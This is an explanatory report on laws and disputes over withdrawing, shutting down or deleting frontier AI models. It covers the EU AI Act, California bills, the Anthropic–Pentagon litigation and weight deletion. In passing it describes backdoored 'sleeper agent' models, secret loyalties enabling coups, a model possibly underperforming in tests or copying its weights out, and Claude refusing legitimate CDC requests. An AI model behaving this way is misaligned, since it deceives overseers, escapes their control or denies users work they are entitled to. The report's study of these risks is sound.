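The European Union has the clearest legal power to take a general-purpose model off the market. California and New York mostly require disclosure. The table includes SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, because it came closest to creating a statutory shutdown duty in the United States.

| Law | Stopping a release | Stopping a model in service | Stopping training |
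|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission can restrict supply, but does not approve each model in advance | Commission can require withdrawal or recall | No express power |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Attorney general could have asked a court | Attorney general could have asked a court | Attorney general could have asked a court |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No |
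| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Security assessment and registration for many public services | Authorities can suspend the service | No |

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the Act, withdrawal means only stopping further supply, while a recall also aims to retrieve or disable copies that customers already have.

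The Commission can request a measure only if it considers the measure necessary and appropriate. It can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and a scientific panel can alert it to a danger. Before making a request, it may open talks with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer binding instead of taking the model off the market.

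The Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it gives the Commission no clear power to halt a training run or to end purely internal use in another country. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have publicly required any provider to withdraw or recall a model since then.

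SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began to train a covered model, which meant stopping the training and operation of the model and its derivatives. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write down when they would carry out a full shutdown and consider whether a sudden one might disrupt critical infrastructure. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly. The attorney general would have had to sue a developer that broke the law and ask a court for an order.

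Critics feared that the shutdown duty would end the release of open-weight models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if its maker might later shut it down. Since a developer cannot recall downloaded copies, a literal duty to shut them down would have made open release impossible. The bill's sponsors narrowed the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, which answered the objection but left downloaded copies running. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

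California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state cannot forbid a release, but it can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company breaks its own published framework. A promise to withdraw a dangerous model would therefore have some legal force as long as it stayed in the framework. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for this law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the state may not be able to enforce a promise in the policy.

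New York's legislature originally went further. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature later replaced that ban with rules that resemble California's and take effect in January 2027. Amodei counts Illinois's SB 315, passed in early 2026, among the transparency laws. California may return to the idea it abandoned. In November 2026 it unveiled proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

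China's rules give officials more direct control over AI services offered to the public. A provider whose chatbot could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. The authorities can suspend the service if the provider seriously breaks the rules or refuses to correct a fault. The rules deal mostly with content and exclude research that is not open to the public, so they are not evidence that China could quickly halt a dangerous training run, although the state has many other ways to pressure a company.

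Britain has no statute designed to stop a frontier model. Lord Holmes's private member's bill of 2025 would create an AI Authority but contains no emergency shutdown power. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let ministers give national security directions to operators of essential services, including large data centres. Such a direction might cover the machines a model runs on, but the bill addresses network security rather than the dangers of AI models.

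### Voluntary promises, bills and a lawsuit

President Trump's administration has relied mainly on developers' cooperation. An executive order in June 2026 asked them to give the government access to their models voluntarily, the Miami Herald reported. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so officials can criticise a company that breaks it but cannot use it to take a model offline.

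Several members of Congress want binding rules. Besides the ban that Sanders and Casar propose, Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan has released an updated FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that it would set a minimum federal standard and treat recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. A bill that Anthropic wrote is also circulating. None of these proposals is law, and any bill this Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse. The next Congress may be more receptive. *‘Beyond our control’*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, attributes safety legislation's improved prospects to public concern and the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections.

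A court might act before Congress does. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, has a headline about a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that seeks to stop AI development. The headline does not name the plaintiffs or the court, so it is little help in judging the suit's chances. An American court can order a company to stop an activity, but the plaintiffs would have to prove a legal wrong. In a federal court they would also have to show they faced a concrete and imminent injury, which is difficult when the feared disaster has not happened.

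### Regulatory capture and small developers

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, is the best-known critic of Anthropic's proposals. In October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape their own regulation to benefit themselves. A licensing system could benefit Anthropic because it would burden small competitors most. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Amodei's June proposals also have a commercial purpose, as they could strengthen Anthropic's credibility with investors and its market position.

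Anthropic does have an interest in such rules, but that doesn't show that they are unnecessary. Who would have to comply with them is a better test than Anthropic's motive. Amodei replies that the regulation he has supported applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Quartz (2026) reported that he has also rejected a ban on open-weight models, although he acknowledged that it "would protect U.S. AI companies from competition".

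Sacks objects to the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of the threshold in California's law and, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), about one hundredth of the computing power behind today's leading models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October he warned that the bill Anthropic had written would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". More companies will cross a fixed threshold as computers get cheaper.

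The revenue and research spending tests in Anthropic's June framework would exclude most start-ups, however much computing power they used. Sacks's criticism would therefore be much stronger against a bill without those tests. Anthropic also proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing computing power with measures of what a model can do. The switch to capability measures could bring small developers back in. But if a small company trained a model that could help design a pathogen, exempting the company would protect competition but reduce safety. Newsom raised this objection to SB 1047, and no threshold based on size can fully meet it.

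Sacks also argues that companies can slow down without Washington's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Anthropic has since shown that a single company can do so by delaying the training of its next model. But it cannot make its competitors wait too, which is the reason for a law.

### Delay and competition with China

In August 2026 Sacks called the plan for a regulator a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He predicted that models would wait for tests while China moved ahead. Amodei's own essay lends this some support. He wrote that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval, and worried that regulators would hold up medicines discovered with AI. Much of that time goes on clinical trials, which an AI model does not need, but even a one-year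 delay could make a model obsolete.

The waiting period for self-improvement would be shorter. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If all progress stopped, a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. Less would be lost in practice, because staff could still do research with older models, but repeated waits would use up more. Amodei wants to offset the delays with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and he supports three bills that would do this. His plan is therefore much less attractive to someone who doubts that export controls work.

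### Political control

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a French AI video company, complained that Amodei's lengthy writing about controlling AI never addressed how to control the officials who would hold a kill switch. Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) warns that an international system could import foreign restrictions on speech. It also notes that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of fake news and spam, although the model now looks primitive. An official with the same fears might have blocked it for much longer.

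Le Pogam's complaint is slightly unfair to Amodei's June essay, which limited the power to four dangers and called for safeguards against favouritism. But those safeguards depend on details he left open, such as who appoints the head of the agency and how quickly a company can appeal. An agency that could reject a model for "unacceptable risk" without defining the term would have wide discretion to punish a company the president disliked.

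American officials have intervened in these decisions even without a licensing law. In May 2026 the White House vetoed wider access to Mythos, though Mowshowitz thought in *AI #167* that it probably had no legal right to. After the government used export controls against Fable 5 in June, an official said that any future model above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary licensing system and suggested a political motive, but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models.

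Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the United States had no clear answer to who should make such a decision or what evidence should justify it. A statute could settle both questions, and a developer could then ask a court to overturn an order that lacked the required evidence. The developer would still lose customers while it waited for a ruling, so even an unlawful order could harm it considerably.

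## Armed forces that rely on a model, and fears of military or corporate misuse

An army plans its operations around the tools it expects to have. If a supplier can disable one of those tools or change how it behaves during a battle, soldiers may die because of the company's decision. A commander in combat often cannot wait for service to return or switch to a competitor's model, as an ordinary chatbot customer can.

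The military can also argue that a company's restrictions on lawful military use are undemocratic. Voters elect the government that commands the armed forces, and legislatures and courts limit what it may do with them. On this view, a company that forbids a lawful use replaces their judgment with that of its unelected managers. Pete Hegseth, who heads the American Department of Defense (the Trump administration calls it the Department of War), used this argument against Anthropic in February 2026. He wrote that the president and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, reproduces his post and much of the evidence in the dispute that followed.

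Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the case more mildly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to a supplier selling the military an essential AI system and then reserving control over its lawful uses, because commanders cannot be sure what the system will do.

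Both arguments have limits. Any arms manufacturer can refuse to renew a contract or sell spare parts, and armies protect themselves by stockpiling and buying from several suppliers. "Lawful" is also a looser limit than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret, and a court may review their opinion years later or never. The democratic argument is therefore stronger for uses that a legislature has considered than for uses that new technology has made possible and no law addresses.

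### Anthropic's two exclusions

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's rules for these models were looser than its rules for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

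Anthropic gave a different reason for each exclusion. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably, given the harm a mistake might do. His objection to mass surveillance was partly legal. An agency can already buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, and AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed profile of almost anyone. Amodei argued that existing law was not written with this in mind. The exclusion for autonomous weapons could therefore lapse as models improve, while the one for mass surveillance would remain until the law changed.

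Anthropic had little power to enforce either limit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude. In a June interview, Amodei said he did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed 156 people, according to Amnesty International. He added that such a use would not have broken either limit.

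Anthropic also told the courts that it had no kill switch, meaning it had no technical way to disable a model that is already running. In an April filing, described in Axios' *Anthropic*, it argued that it could neither see nor control its models once the Pentagon had deployed them. An installed copy of Claude does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it remotely. To update it, Anthropic has to supply a whole new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before using it.

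This was a good defence against the charge that Anthropic might sabotage an operation, but it also means only the government could withdraw a delivered model that turned out to be dangerous.

However, Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior through training before delivering it, so the model may refuse requests that the contract allows. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Nobody found any bad intent, but the incident shows that a safeguard aimed at dangerous users can also obstruct legitimate ones.

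### From the ultimatum to the ban

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, which made it harder for his negotiators to compromise with one supplier.

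Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said that Anthropic's leaders discussed exceptions to the two limits at a meeting on 4 December, and that they said the military would have to call Anthropic in real time to get permission. Michael regarded this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. Michael's complaint still has some force, because an exception that requires a phone call is of little use to a unit under missile attack.

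Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged equipment out of military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. This account of the threat comes from Anthropic's head of policy, who was at the meeting, and the government did not dispute it in court. Hegseth never used the Act against Anthropic.

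Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, rather than private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the demand. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

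Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply it with AI, reportedly without the limits Anthropic had wanted. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater". His opinion is weak evidence about the deal, since he was criticising a competitor that had just taken his company's customer. If the safety layer can block answers while a model is running, it gives OpenAI a stronger technical restraint than Anthropic had. Claude Gov's monitoring system could only record how risky a request looked, and Anthropic could not read the results.

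Many civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's staffing, blocked access on the day of Trump's order. The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to stop using Claude, even though it had called the model an unacceptable threat to national security. Either the danger was less urgent than the Pentagon claimed, or Claude was hard to replace, or both. By early October it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System, military software for analysing intelligence and identifying targets.

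### What the Pentagon feared

The Pentagon put its reasons in writing only after Hegseth had announced the decision. On 2 March, the next working day, Michael signed a four-page memorandum claiming that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. Two days later he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

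On 17 March Michael repeated the claim in a sworn statement to the court, saying it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a second statement a week later, he no longer mentioned a shutdown and discussed only the danger of updates. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that access to a running model was not the Pentagon's "true concern", but that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version by training it to follow the company's moral views.

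The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took these changes as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. Poisoning is still technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour from the larger models. A customer who did not know the trigger could easily miss such a fault.

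Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon tests each new model thoroughly, and the government offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. That settled the legal question, but it does not prove that such tests would catch a well-hidden fault. Models from OpenAI, Google or any other developer carry the same danger, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. The government relied instead on its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

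### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two supply chain statutes, and a challenge under one of them goes directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended all the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the statute before it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. Their order was provisional, so it did not settle whether the designation was lawful.

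The final rulings also differed. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| Question | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What is a supply chain risk? | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
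| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did officials punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No, they acted because of the contract dispute |
| Did they have to hear Anthropic first? | Yes, since nothing was urgent | No, a later review was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside; agencies may not enforce Trump's ban | Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

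Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the statutes. Lin held that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary engaged in sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that her conclusion was reasonable under the statute she applied, but thought the second statute covered more. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and the majority counted this as manipulating the product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

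The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin relied on Michael's memorandum, which gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The D.C. Circuit majority pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy from Anthropic and kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. But the courts were reviewing different measures. Lin was considering a ban across the whole government and a boycott by every military contractor, which the government conceded Hegseth had no legal power to order. The D.C. Circuit was considering only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain, a narrower measure that is easier to explain by military need.

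Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling. She thought "manipulate", in a list that begins with sabotage, should mean deception or subversion. Otherwise, in her view, the government could designate any contractor that honestly enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. National Law Review suggested that under the majority's reading, a software company might qualify because it could cut off a customer who did not pay, or because it could send out updates.

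Under this reading, the Pentagon could treat a remote kill switch as grounds for exclusion, even though the switch would let a developer withdraw a dangerous model quickly. Training a model to refuse some tasks may be sufficient grounds on its own. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials, including a former director of national intelligence, warned the court that this reading would discourage developers from adopting safeguards at all.

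On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government's supporters cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI against it. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) called a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

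Several questions will remain even if Anthropic wins. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous weapons, or whether the surveillance Anthropic feared would be legal. Neither ruled on whether the government could have forced Anthropic to supply the model, as Hegseth had also threatened. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, so a win would not require it to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. She also rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not argued it fully enough.

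### Compelled supply and seizure

A developer that fears military misuse can refuse a contract, withhold its next model or delete the weights, but a government that wants the model badly enough may not accept this. Lin argued that Hegseth's mention of the Defense Production Act showed he did not really consider Anthropic a saboteur, since the threat implied that the company was essential to national security. A government can need a product and distrust its maker, so the two positions are not quite contradictory. Still, forcing Anthropic to supply the military would have been a strange response to distrust, because the military would then have depended on a supplier with a new grievance.

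The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other work. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. During the Covid-19 pandemic, presidents used the Act to obtain ventilators and vaccine supplies. In 2023 President Biden used other powers under the Act to issue an order requiring AI developers to report on their most powerful models. Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither use of the Act forced a company to hand over or change a model.

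The Commerce Department's regulations under the Act let a supplier reject an order on several grounds, unless the department directs otherwise. Three of these could matter to an AI developer. A supplier can refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could argue that its two exclusions were such terms. A supplier can refuse to provide something it does not supply, such as a version of Claude retrained to drop its refusals. It can also refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, which might protect a shelved model. No court appears to have applied these rules to an AI model, so predictions about them are speculative.

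An order to supply an existing model would be easier to defend than an order to create a new one. Anthropic already sold a version of Claude to the military, and its two exclusions were mainly written terms. The government could have ordered the same model without them. Removing refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model would have required its engineers to do new work against their will. The company might have argued that this was compelled speech, a question no court has settled for model training. Reluctant engineers might also have done the job badly, and the Pentagon would have struggled to tell poor work from sabotage.

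The government would need a different legal basis to take a model's weights by force. The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The Supreme Court had ruled a year earlier, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during a war. A provision of the 1948 draft law lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote it with factories and mines in mind, and whether a court would extend it to model weights is pure speculation. If the government lawfully took a model, the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation.

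The government may not need to seize a model if it already has a copy. Anthropic delivers its military models to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors and cannot access them afterwards. An agency that kept using its copy after the contract ended might have to pay damages, but Anthropic could not stop it. The copy would gradually fall behind newer models, though, and the agency would have trouble improving it without Anthropic's staff.

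A developer therefore has the most control before it delivers a model. After delivery, its main leverage is withholding the next version, since deleting its own weights would leave the military's copies in place. Deletion would work only if the government had not yet obtained the model, and even then a developer that erased the weights after receiving a valid order could be prosecuted for disobeying it. Before it receives an order, a developer does not appear to be required by American law to preserve a model for the government's benefit, although it may have to keep evidence for a lawsuit.

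Governments can also put pressure on a company without compelling it. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Anthropic could survive this, and the D.C. Circuit noted reports that the company's value had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller developer might have given in before any court heard its case. In June the same government used export controls against another of Anthropic's models, so a company may face more than one threat at a time.

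Some other governments have broader powers to compel companies. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A Chinese developer that wanted to keep a model away from the security services would have little legal ground to refuse and no independent court like Lin's to protect it. American officials can therefore argue that an American company's refusal weakens only its own country, but whether it does depends on what the company refuses. If Claude really was too unreliable to control weapons, using it to control them would not have strengthened the United States.

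### A model that serves only its owner

A company that decides a model is too dangerous for the public can keep using it internally. It might use the model to speed up its research, find weaknesses in a competitor's computers, trade on financial markets or plan a lobbying campaign. Some of these uses are legal and others are crimes, but outsiders would have trouble detecting any of them. Employees may notice, and some have voiced fears about unreleased models, but the company can limit access to a small group.

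In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, working with the evaluation group Apollo Research, described two dangers of developers using their own models internally. A company might let its models automate AI research until nobody could follow or control the process. It might also gain so much economic and technical power, before governments noticed, that they could no longer restrain it. The paper recommended that developers apply their safety frameworks to internal models, specify who may use those models and for what, and share selected information with the government.

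Anthropic's Risk Reports and California's disclosure law have since put parts of this advice into practice, but they mainly cover whether the model itself might cause a catastrophe and reveal much less about what the managers use it for.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, writing for the research organisation Forethought, considered the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize a state normally needs the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do their work, a very small group might succeed without them. The three researchers described three ways this could happen:

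- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey him.
- Developers or intruders could give widely used systems a secret loyalty, which would show only when it was needed.
- A few people could have sole access to a model that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

The first route gives Anthropic another reason to exclude autonomous weapons, besides their unreliability. A soldier can disobey an order to fire on protesters, but a perfectly reliable drone would obey unless someone had trained it to refuse. The second route generalizes the Pentagon's fear of poisoned models. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders would protect against a coup, but the company that trained it would have decided in advance which orders were unlawful. The military would have to trust the company's judgment as well as its honesty.

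Amodei acknowledged the danger from his own industry in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the January 2026 essay that the Pentagon later included in its evidence against Anthropic. The essay is mostly about governments, and calls for firm limits on AI abuses by democracies as well as dictatorships. But it also lists AI companies among those who might seize power, because they control the models, the computers and the expertise, and have daily contact with millions of users. This admission is somewhat more credible because Amodei had little to gain commercially from it.

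No developer is known to have used a secret model to take political power, and the scenario depends on several uncertain steps. The developer would need a model much better than its competitors' and would have to act before they caught up. It would also need access to weapons or to people who had them, unless control of computer networks was enough. Smaller abuses, such as spying on a competitor or manipulating a market, are more plausible because they would not require a decisive lead.

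Keeping a dangerous model inside the company may still be safer than releasing it to everyone, including people who would use it to make weapons. If a single epidemic would be a catastrophe, it is better for a few hundred supervised employees to have access than millions of strangers. Restricting access also gives defenders time to prepare, and Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview for this reason.

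That argument supports restriction but not secrecy. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview publicly and named some of its partners, so the government and Anthropic's competitors knew that the model existed and roughly what it could do. Davidson and his co-authors recommended that developers share powerful abilities with several independent parties, so that no single group has them alone. Sharing may reduce the danger from a model whose main risk is the advantage it gives its owner, but each extra user adds to the danger of a model that could design pathogens. These concerns conflict when a model has both kinds of ability, such as one that excels at biology and hacking. The developer of such a model could let outside inspectors examine how the company uses it without letting them use it themselves.

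The armed forces, too, are less exposed to a sudden shutdown if they buy models from several developers, and a hidden loyalty in one company's model would then affect only part of their systems. But if every developer must accept "any lawful use" to win a contract, having more suppliers does nothing to restrain a government that misuses the models.

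## Whether a dangerous model should be destroyed or kept

A developer that withdraws or shelves a dangerous model still has the weights, and while they exist someone can run the model again. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, imagines a developer discovering, some time after deploying a model, that it can help build biological weapons, break into computers or improve itself. He thinks the developer must then be able to stop it at once, and pictures data centres with petrol in the sprinklers. Keeping the weights afterwards might be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them to a computer beyond the company's control. Haggstrom considers such a late discovery plausible because people kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release, and because a capable model might deliberately do badly in tests.

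Even a small yearly risk of theft adds up. If thieves had a 2 per cent chance of success each year (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one), they would have about an 18 per cent chance over ten years. But the danger falls with time, because thieves have less use for an old model once newer ones with the same abilities are widely available. The case for deletion is therefore strongest soon after the developer discovers the danger, which is also when the model is worth most to researchers and customers.

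Deletion also protects against a developer changing its mind, as OpenAI did over GPT-4o. A company short of money would be tempted to sell a model it had already paid to train, and new managers or a buyer might not share the fears of the people who withdrew it. A government might seize the weights. Once the weights are gone, anyone who wants the model back has to train it again, which gives others time to object.

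### Closing a whole company

*A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, goes much further. It proposes that one of the leading developers, no matter which, should close and announce that it is doing so because powerful AI could end the human race and nobody knows how to make it safe.

Developers usually reply that if they stopped, someone else would build the same thing. According to the essay, governments could hardly ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that closed because it feared its own product. At least three AI companies have said they might prefer to slow down but that their competitors would carry on recklessly, so if a company stopped, it would suggest that an agreement was possible. The essay concedes that closure probably would not bring about an agreement or good regulation by itself, but considers the present approach,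 in which companies race and do some safety research on the side, even less likely to work.

The developers' objection is largely right about delay. Closing a company postpones a dangerous ability by roughly the company's lead over the next competitor, which Amodei estimates at months rather than years. Closing a company that is not the leader might not postpone the ability at all. Under the essay's proposal, any company could be the one to close, so the case for it depends almost entirely on the example the closure would set. A few months can still be valuable if people use them well. Defenders used the first months of Mythos Preview to find and repair software flaws, but they needed the model to do it.

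The objection is weaker if the main fear is theft or accident, because each additional dangerous model adds to the risk. Suppose three companies each hold such a model, and each has a 10 per cent chance of losing control in a given year. The chance that at least one model gets out is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If one company closes and deletes its weights, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. These figures are also invented, and the calculation holds only if the companies' risks are independent and the remaining two grow no more careless. Staff who lose their jobs might also join a competitor and speed up its work.

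There is little evidence about whether a company that closed voluntarily would influence others. One reader of the essay looked for a tobacco company that had closed once everyone knew smoking was harmful, and found none. The nearest case anyone offered was Patagonia, whose owners gave most of its shares to an environmental nonprofit in 2022, but the company still operates. Other readers predicted that the public would see closure as an excuse by a company that was losing the race, or that a competitor would advertise itself as the firm that could handle such powerful technology safely. These predictions are guesses, as is the essay's prediction that closure would alarm policymakers.

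The company would also stop doing safety research. The essay replies that the company could instead use its existing models and spend all its money on this research and on coordination between developers. To do this, it would have to keep some weights, so someone can favour closing a company without wanting to delete its models.

Another reader expected the American government to demand the weights, chips and research for national security and pass them to a contractor or a competitor. The essay's defenders thought this was far from certain, and doubted that officials could build an organisation as capable as the one that had closed. The researchers could also refuse to work for whoever received the equipment. If the company deleted its weights before announcing the closure, the government could take over only the hardware, code and data. But the company would be destroying its most valuable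 property without asking its shareholders or creditors. Under Delaware law, directors normally need the votes of a majority of the shares to dissolve a company. Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, its board could stop training models much more easily than close the business.

### What the weights are good for

The best reason to keep a dangerous model is to find out what went wrong. Records show what the model did, but researchers need the weights to repeat the behaviour under different conditions, look for its cause inside the model and check whether a proposed repair works. A developer that deletes a model with an unexplained fault may train the same fault into the next one. This argument is much weaker when the danger comes from an ability, such as skill at designing pathogens, because the developer already knows what is wrong. Keeping the model for study also adds risk, since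 every researcher with access to a working copy could leak it.

Investigators and courts may also need the model as evidence. Someone who blames a death on a chatbot's advice might want an expert to test whether it tends to give such advice, and the developer might want to test it for its own defence. A company that deleted the model after an accident would look as if it had something to hide. OpenAI is already in a similar dispute over deleted data. Law360 reported that in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company's lawyers to hand over internal messages about its deletion of datasets that authors say contained pirated books. According to Copyhype (2026), a group of newspapers asked for sanctions in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI had deleted other key evidence.

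Storing a retired model's weights costs little because the model no longer needs the expensive computers that answer customers' requests. Scientists want to compare old models with new ones, and a developer may hope to return a dangerous model to service once it has better safeguards.

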